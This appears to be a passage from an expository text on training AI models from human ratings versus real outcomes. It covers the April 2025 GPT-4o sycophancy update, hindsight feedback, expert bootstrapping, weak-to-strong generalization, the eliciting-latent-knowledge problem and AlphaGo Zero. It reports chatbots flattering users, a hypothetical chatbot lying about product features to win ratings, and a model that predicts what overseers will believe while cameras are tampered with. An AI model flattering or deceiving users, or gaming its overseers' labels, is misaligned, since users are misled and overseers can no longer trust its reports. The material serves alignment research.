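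Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model when its replies drift too far from the original model's. In the example, that is roughly like stopping after a few rounds. The penalty prevents the worst results but also holds back useful changes. Better ratings would help more. If raters approved 95% of correct replies instead of 70%, 84% of replies would be correct after ten rounds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

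On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in human evaluators without improving the replies, which is close to the example of the quotations.

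OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

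A change in weights can change which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 2 points above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores 1 point higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores half a point higher, and training begins to favour flattery.

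OpenAI's checks before the release didn't reveal the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same circular test problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

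By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to block future releases over problems such as hallucination or personality, even when user tests look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates early. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

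The episode has an advantage over the reading experiment because it happened in a real product with full-scale training. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs-up signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

### How often chatbots side with their users

More recent studies have found milder sycophancy in many chatbots. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean overview, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in Science in March 2026. They gave 11 models descriptions of situations in which people had asked for advice. Human respondents endorsed the person's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In about 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where most commenters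 had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The Reddit majority's view is only an opinion, and perhaps a harsh one, but the commenters had no reason to please the person asking.

The same study included an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again. If users reward agreement in this way, a model trained on their ratings will agree with them more.

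*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar conflict in an experiment by Hall and Hart, who had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those who got an agreeable chatbot enjoyed the conversation more, while those whose chatbot challenged them wrote longer messages and felt they had learned more. A popular chatbot on its default settings had much the same effect as the agreeable one. The participants rated their own learning, so the experiment doesn't show that being challenged led them to better decisions.

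Factual questions allow a more reliable test of sycophancy because the right answer is known. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that simple follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" could make models change their answers 46% of the time. But as the title of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests, a model may also change its answer because it was uncertain to begin with, in which case it is often right to reconsider. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) deals with this by counting only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. Its sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. The rate was higher in all three models tested when the user stated the opinion over several rounds.

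Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (Nature, April 2026, cited in *Pander Score*, 2026) found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This matters even if a developer never rewards agreement directly, because many users like warmth. According to research cited in *SWAY* (2026), sycophantic replies can make people more confident in what they already believe without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. People who feel more confident after a reply are unlikely to give it a thumbs-down.

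*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also cites a study that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because the study included only people who had been harmed, it can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm. But it shows why a rating given during a conversation may be a bad guide to how the conversation affects the person.

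### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who follows bad advice often finds out later that it was bad. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed waiting until that point, or simulating it, before asking for the rating. They distinguish two ways to value a conversation. In simplified form, these are

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*).

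Here *s* is a possible state of the world, and *U*(*s*) is how well things turn out for the user in that state. *b*(*s*) is the probability the user assigns to *s* after the conversation, and *p*(*s*) is the probability from a separate model of the world that has no access to the conversation. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but this doesn't change the probabilities in the hindsight value.

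Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues give a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. The cheapest suitable product scores 1, and more expensive ones score less. A truthful chatbot leads the customer to buy nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. Another chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the customer, who is 90% sure that this is true, buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1, so an immediate rating rewards the false statement and a rating after delivery penalises it.

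Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot this way, using a language model with 70 billion parameters to simulate both the customer and the outcome.

1. The researchers generated three products with a price and eight features each. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them.
2. The simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops and decided whether to buy anything.
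3. The simulator supplied the outcome. With "partial hindsight", this was only whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. With "oracle hindsight", it included the full set of information.
4. The simulated customer said which shop had given better service, taking the outcome into account.

Liang and colleagues then used about 10,000 such comparisons for preference training. For the comparison group, they left out the third step, so the customer judged the service right after the conversation.

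In simulated tests of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average value customers actually received was −0.71, much worse than if they had bought nothing. Partial hindsight produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a positive average value, 0.18.

They then tested two versions of a slightly larger chatbot on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and then everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

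| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. The ratings given after participants saw the outcome differed greatly, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. However, nobody spent their own money or took a television home. The outcome was a message on a screen in a study that took about five minutes, so participants had no time to forget the conversation or to blame the result on something else.

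### Whether simulated consequences can replace real ones

The shopping experiment is a favourable case for simulation because the researchers had written down every feature of every product, which made simulated outcomes easy to get right and to check. No such list exists for advice about a career or a painful knee.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors by misleading the user. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. The value to the customer fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

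The argument addresses errors in what the user believes, but not systematic errors in the simulator. Suppose a simulator gives a useless food supplement a 90% chance of helping and an effective treatment a 60% chance. A chatbot trained on its outcomes will learn to recommend the supplement, without deceiving anyone about what the simulator predicts. Training would reinforce answers that exploit the simulator's errors, as it does with a rater's errors. Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator makes this more likely, because the two may make the same errors.

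Liang and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones. In ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the simulated customer always preferred the same shop as the majority, and 95% of its actions matched people's. Ten matches out of ten are consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%. The comparison also tested only how customers behave, not whether the simulator predicts consequences correctly. To test that, researchers would have to train one chatbot on simulated outcomes and another on real ones, then compare how their users fare.

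Partial hindsight may also fail to show customers what a chatbot left out. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770 that also had them. The customer learned that the $950 machine had adjustable racks, and so had no reason to complain. As with heart attack tests, the outcome was known only for the option that somebody chose. Rewarding chatbots for satisfied buyers can therefore still teach them to leave things out.

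Real consequences can also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a rating can miss if it covers only the early consequences. In one example, each month's benefit is worth between 0 and 1, and each month counts 10% less than the one before. If the first month is month 0, the benefits after month *N* can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most 0.9^(*N*+1)/0.1. This limit is 9 units for a rating that covers only the first month and about 2.5 for one made a year later. For decisions with lasting effects, a developer would have to wait years for it to become small.

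### Asking users again later

Another option is to ask real users for a second rating. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that does this. After a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, it prompts the user to rate the chatbot's reply. It then checks the user's Gmail for a message, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows the user the old conversation and prompts them for a new rating.

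Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the reply in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. Relevance ratings fell in 36 cases and rose in 18.

These numbers show little more than that people revise their ratings. The fall in trust only just met the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five qualities the researchers tested. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework. The study had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a new event, so some of the fall may come from being asked twice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that a matching email doesn't prove the user acted on the advice.

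The interviews show more clearly what a later rating can add. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe and found that it was confusing and made less food than expected. Another raised a rating after reading several papers and having more time to think about the reply's accuracy.

Collecting such ratings is slow, whereas Liang and colleagues' simulator produced its 10,000 comparisons in a little over two days. The participants who gave the ratings received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 per pair of ratings, not counting the cost of building and running the system. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on their 71 pairs, which would be far too few.

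A later rating is still an opinion, and it improves on the first only if the user has learned something in between. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and told colleagues about it with complete confidence. The policy had been repealed, and the participant lowered the rating only because a colleague happened to know this.

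## Whether a model can outdo the labellers it copies

Long before anyone trained a neural network on radiology reports, psychologists fitted simple formulas to experts' judgements. The formula was often slightly more accurate than the expert, although it had learned only from that expert's answers. A large modern model can sometimes improve on its labellers by much more, because it has already learned about the world from other data. Neither effect reliably corrects an error that the labellers always make.

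### Copying a clinician with a formula

By 1959, the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the results of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, for 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had been clearly diagnosed with either psychosis, such as schizophrenia, or neurosis, an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists use each patient's 11 questionnaire scores to rate the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

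Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used these ratings to build a copy of each psychologist. The copy was a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with whatever weights best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg didn't use the diagnoses to build the copies, only to test them:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Copy of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
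| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Copy of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The copies of 25 of the 29 psychologists were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. When Goldberg built each copy from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the copy was still more accurate 72% of the time.

Goldberg's explanation is that a tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same set of scores differently on Friday than on Monday, while a formula always gives them the same rating. The scores don't predict this variation, so fitting the formula removes it, just as a model trained on the careless labeller's X-rays could learn the right answers. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists also removes most of the variation, which is probably why copying the average gained nothing. But the copy can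 rate a new patient without any psychologists, instead of needing all 29.

One weakness of the test was that the diagnoses were also clinicians' opinions, though based on more information. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably because nobody had used the questionnaire to diagnose them. In two of those groups the typical copy beat the typical psychologist, but in the largest it did worse, with a correlation of 0.13 against 0.20. The case for copying therefore also depends on later studies.

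### Knowledge, consistency and predictability

Psychologists use an equation called the lens model to separate the reasons why a judge is right or wrong. In simplified form, it is

judge's accuracy = knowledge × consistency × predictability.

Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes. Predictability is how well the best weighted sum of the available facts predicts the outcome. Consistency is how closely the judge's answers fit a second weighted sum of the same facts, chosen to match those answers. Knowledge is the correlation between the two sums, and it is high when the judge weights the facts roughly as the first sum does.

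Suppose a doctor estimates how long patients will stay in hospital from their age and blood tests, with a knowledge of 0.8, a consistency of 0.75 and a predictability of 0.7. The doctor's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 0.42. A formula that copies the doctor has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A formula fitted to the actual lengths of stay has a knowledge and a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.70.

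More estimates from the same doctor could never raise the copy above 0.56, because copying removes the doctor's inconsistency but not the doctor's wrong beliefs. If the doctor wrongly believes that a harmless blood result means a long stay, the copy will give that result too much weight for every patient. The image model that beat its report labels on knee effusions probably gained in much the same way as the doctor's copy, by averaging out differences between radiologists' thresholds.

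The full equation has a second term for whatever the judge knows that a weighted sum leaves out, such as how ill the patient looks or how two results interact:

*C* × √(1 − consistency²) × √(1 − predictability²).

Here *C* is the correlation between the part of the judgements that the judge's formula fails to explain and the part of the outcomes that the best formula fails to explain. In the example, the two square roots multiply to about 0.47, so the doctor would need a *C* above about 0.3 to beat the copy, which would take a lot of extra knowledge. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers and found an average *C* of only 0.05. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, the copies' 0.64, and the predictability of the outcomes 0.79. The figures for the formulas are probably somewhat high, because the lens model fits and tests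 them on the same cases.

### How much copying helps

This method is called judgemental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) mentions three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concludes that it improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it even when they have no outcomes to check it against.

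A model that copies its labellers seems to outdo them slightly. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 52 tasks and found that copying raised the correlation with the correct answer by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts, and zero on the 14 medical tasks. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a smaller set of studies, the average gain rose to 0.23. That larger figure depends on the corrections, so a hospital shouldn't count on a gain that large.

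The copy's success might suggest that it has captured the expert's wisdom about how much each fact matters. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes a test of that idea. Dawes and a colleague kept the direction of each variable, for example that higher test scores predict higher grades, but chose its weight at random. They also tried giving all the variables equal weight:

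| What the judges predicted | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

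Random weights did about as well as the expert's weights, or better, and equal weights beat the copy every time. Weights matter less than one would expect because formulas with different weights often give similar answers. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and measured on the same scale, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which factors to look at and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them.

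The last column shows that outcomes don't help much when there are too few of them. The grades came from only 90 students, with 10 variables each, and Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal ones. A developer with fewer outcomes than that may do better by giving equal weight to the variables the experts chose.

Copying an expert's overall judgement fails completely when that judgement contains no knowledge. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from copying them at −0.01. But a formula fitted to survival times did predict survival from the doctors' ratings of the separate features.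 The doctors had recorded useful information, but the survival times were needed to find out how to use it.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Goldberg's formulas started with no information about psychosis. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may correctly answer a question that its labeller gets wrong. The labels then only have to show it what task to do.

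Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human labeller. They wanted to know what might happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
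3. They trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to see the best it could do. This is the ceiling.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one experiment on recognising objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image network that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 42%.

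A high score doesn't always mean a more accurate model. Another network in the same experiment recovered 58% of its gap but reached only 60.7% accuracy, because its ceiling was lower.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | With the weakest supervisor and largest student, a "confidence loss" raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% |
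| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs closer in size | A chain of models, each training a slightly larger one, helped the largest students most |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences, added about 10–20 points |

The student nearly always beat its supervisor, which is more than one could expect from copying alone. But the result was weakest on the task closest to preference training. Even the "correct" answers in that task were people's choices between replies, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict approval.

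Weak labels can also make a model worse. Some students solved fewer chess puzzles after training on moves from much weaker supervisors than they had before.

### How the student learns its supervisor's errors

In the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. They were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, not memorising individual examples, since none had come up twice. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

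Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time. They can agree on a correct answer at most 70% of the time, so they agree on a wrong one at least 15% of the time. Since the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, the student has copied at least half of its errors.

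The kind of error matters as much as the number. In a simplified experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor only some of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student barely improved on this supervisor, which resembled the careful labeller with a blind spot. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, like those of the careless labeller, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

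The confidence loss reduces copying by replacing part of each label with the student's own answer. For a yes-or-no question, the training target becomes

(1 − *α*) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + *α* × student's answer,

where the student's answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weight *α* starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer is "yes", the target is 0.3 at the start but 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, later on. Training first pushes the student towards the supervisor's "no" and then lets it disagree.

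The formula also reinforces the student's own mistakes, so it helps only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with the supervisor. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It needs an estimate of what share of answers should be "yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their data and set the cut-off so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes". For other data they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, but an estimate based on radiologists' reports would be too low for any finding the reports often omit.

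*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error, which give some idea of when a student can improve on its supervisor. These limits depend mainly on the supervisor's accuracy, how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and how far the student overfits the supervisor's labels. When the task is to predict a number, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The result needs these assumptions because a student could also disagree by making new mistakes.

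*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) names two ways in which a student model gains, by correcting wrong labels and by learning to handle kinds of examples that the labels didn't cover. Correction is easiest to imagine when a wrongly labelled example resembles many correctly labelled ones. If the labellers make the same error on every case of one kind, the student has no such correct examples to learn from and would need to have learned the right answer elsewhere.

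Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may overstate how far a model can outdo human labellers. First, their large models had probably read the answers to some of the test questions, or something close to them, in text written by people. No such text will exist for questions that people can't answer. The photograph experiment avoids this problem, because the newer networks had never seen a label for any image, and they still recovered about half the gap. Second, a language model has had much more practice at predicting what people write than at imitating a smaller model's odd mistakes, so it may copy human mistakes more readily.

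### Predicting what a human would say

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, had already described where that second problem could lead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planning program then picks the actions whose predicted results look best to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen whatever has happened. The model may use information about the tampering to predict the picture, even though the picture doesn't show it.

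The obvious solution is to train the model to answer questions. People watch videos of a vault, for example, and record whether the diamond inside is safe, and the model learns to give the same answers. Researchers use the name "direct translator" for a system that reports what the model's internal information implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" instead predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two differ in only one of these situations:

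| What happened | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both systems match every label, so training doesn't favour either. If the data also contain the third, where the label is wrong, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

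This problem is complete only when labellers are always wrong about some kind of case. If a labeller misses 60% of the nodules behind the heart, at random, the model will still give such scans a 40% chance of a nodule, so a hospital could find them by lowering the threshold for flagging a scan. If the labeller misses all of them, the labels are the same as if the nodules didn't exist. Any analysis of those labels can then distinguish a model that reports what is in the chest from one that predicts what the labeller will write only by marking the first one wrong.

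### Replies to the argument

The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it will. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The group looks for methods that would work even in the worst case, but a developer might reasonably settle for one that usually works.

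Some researchers hope that direct translation is simpler to learn. The model already contains information about what happened to the diamond, so a translator only has to put this into words, whereas a simulator also has to predict how a person would interpret the video. A penalty for complexity would then favour the translator. But nobody knows in general which would be simpler, because the model's internal information might be very hard to express in human terms, and a model trained on human writing already has much of what it needs to predict people.

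The results of Burns and colleagues support both sides. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But when the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, making it trivial to copy, the average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. Real X-rays don't include the labeller's diagnosis, so this is an extreme test, but it suggests that the good results depended partly on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

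Another proposal is to reward answers that depend on more than the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, considers two worlds that look identical on camera, one with a safe diamond and one with a stolen diamond and a hacked camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, because a person would see the same thing. Training could therefore favour systems whose answers differ between the two worlds. But an answer might vary with some other hidden fact, such as the temperature of the vault, and still be wrong about the diamond.

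Researchers can also look for the information inside the model instead of relying on its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* presents models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in a question. A probe, here a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. So training a model to give wrong answers needn't erase the right ones. But an error tied to a single name may be unusually easy to separate from the truth, and the detector that Wen and colleagues tested was of little use on a model trained on approval.

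A developer also needs correct answers to check that a probe has found the truth and not a prediction of what the labeller would say. If the probe learns from human labels, and people are wrong about every case of some kind, the developer again can't tell which of the two it has found.

Information from outside the labels can resolve it, sometimes with very few cases. In the earlier example, the labeller called 200 of the 10,000 chest X-rays clear when they showed a nodule behind the heart. If a hospital gave CT scans to 250 of the 10,000 patients, chosen at random, it could expect to find about five of these nodules. A perfect human simulator would call all five X-rays clear, while a model that reported what the images showed would report the nodules. The hospital would have to pay for the other 245 scans as well, because nobody knows in advance which cases the labeller got wrong.

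## Training on results in Go, mathematics, code and forecasting

Of the cases here, Go has the most complete results and the easiest to get. Finishing a game takes a minute or two and shows whether the program played well, whereas a hospital that wants to find out what its radiologists have missed has to pay for CT scans of many patients who turn out to be healthy. A final answer in mathematics is almost as easy to check, but it reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Tests of a computer program cover only what somebody thought to test, and the result of a forecast may take months to arrive.

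### Go, where the rules decide who won

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. As Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), the early versions began by training on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

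1. A network takes in the position, gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. At first its answers are random.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, spending more of them on moves that lead to promising positions.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual winner.

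Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and spends 900 of its 1,600 tries on it. The new training target for the move is 900/1,600, or about 56%. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games that human amateurs had played online. They tested both kinds of network on games between professionals:

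| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days (4.9 million games) | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days (29 million games), larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting what a professional would do, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. A developer who tested the two only for agreement with experts would have chosen the weaker player. (The paper's main text says that the human-trained network also predicted winners better, but the detailed results in the table show the opposite.)

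After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That score exaggerates the benefit of giving up human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and learning method but had started from human games. Master also used some handwritten features, so the comparison with the network trained on amateurs' games is still the best way to isolate the effect of giving up human games.

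AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned to read "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn this kind of capture almost at once.

This method works because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. The program can work out exactly what follows any move in any position, and who has won when the game ends. It can also go back and try a move it rejected. Results come quickly too. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about 12 years, but DeepMind ran many at once and finished in three days.

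Even so, training on results corrects only the mistakes that come up in play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained opponents that beat a leading Go program, KataGo, by exploiting its blind spots rather than by playing Go well. KataGo's developer then added positions that exposed these blind spots to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly trained opponent still won 56% of its games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. KataGo's millions of games against itself had probably included few such positions, because a program playing itself gains little by steering towards them.

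### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on whether its answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic were correct. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics, a simple program compared each final answer with the known one. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places, but nothing for the quality of the reasoning.

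Training compares the 16 answers with one another. If an answer's reward is *r*, its "advantage" is

(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four of them are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

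On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's score. The model also began to write longer solutions, in which it reviewed its steps and tried other approaches.

DeepSeek chose not to start by training the model on worked solutions, partly because people writing solutions seldom include the moments when they rechecked a line or gave up on an idea. A model trained to copy such solutions gets little practice at catching its own mistakes.

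Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, including, as DeepSeek acknowledges, web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. This makes it harder to tell how much R1-Zero learned from the results. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, cites a study in which random or even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. In those cases, training probably brought out methods that the model already had. A developer who wants to attribute a model's improvement to the results should therefore compare it with a model that received random rewards, as well as with the model before training.

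### From a correct answer to a correct proof

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. A program that checks only the final answer would reward the first solution as if the method were sound.

Much of mathematics consists of proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a known one. A proof is correct only if every step follows from earlier ones, and until recently somebody had to read it to check. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and their verdict was a very careful expert opinion.

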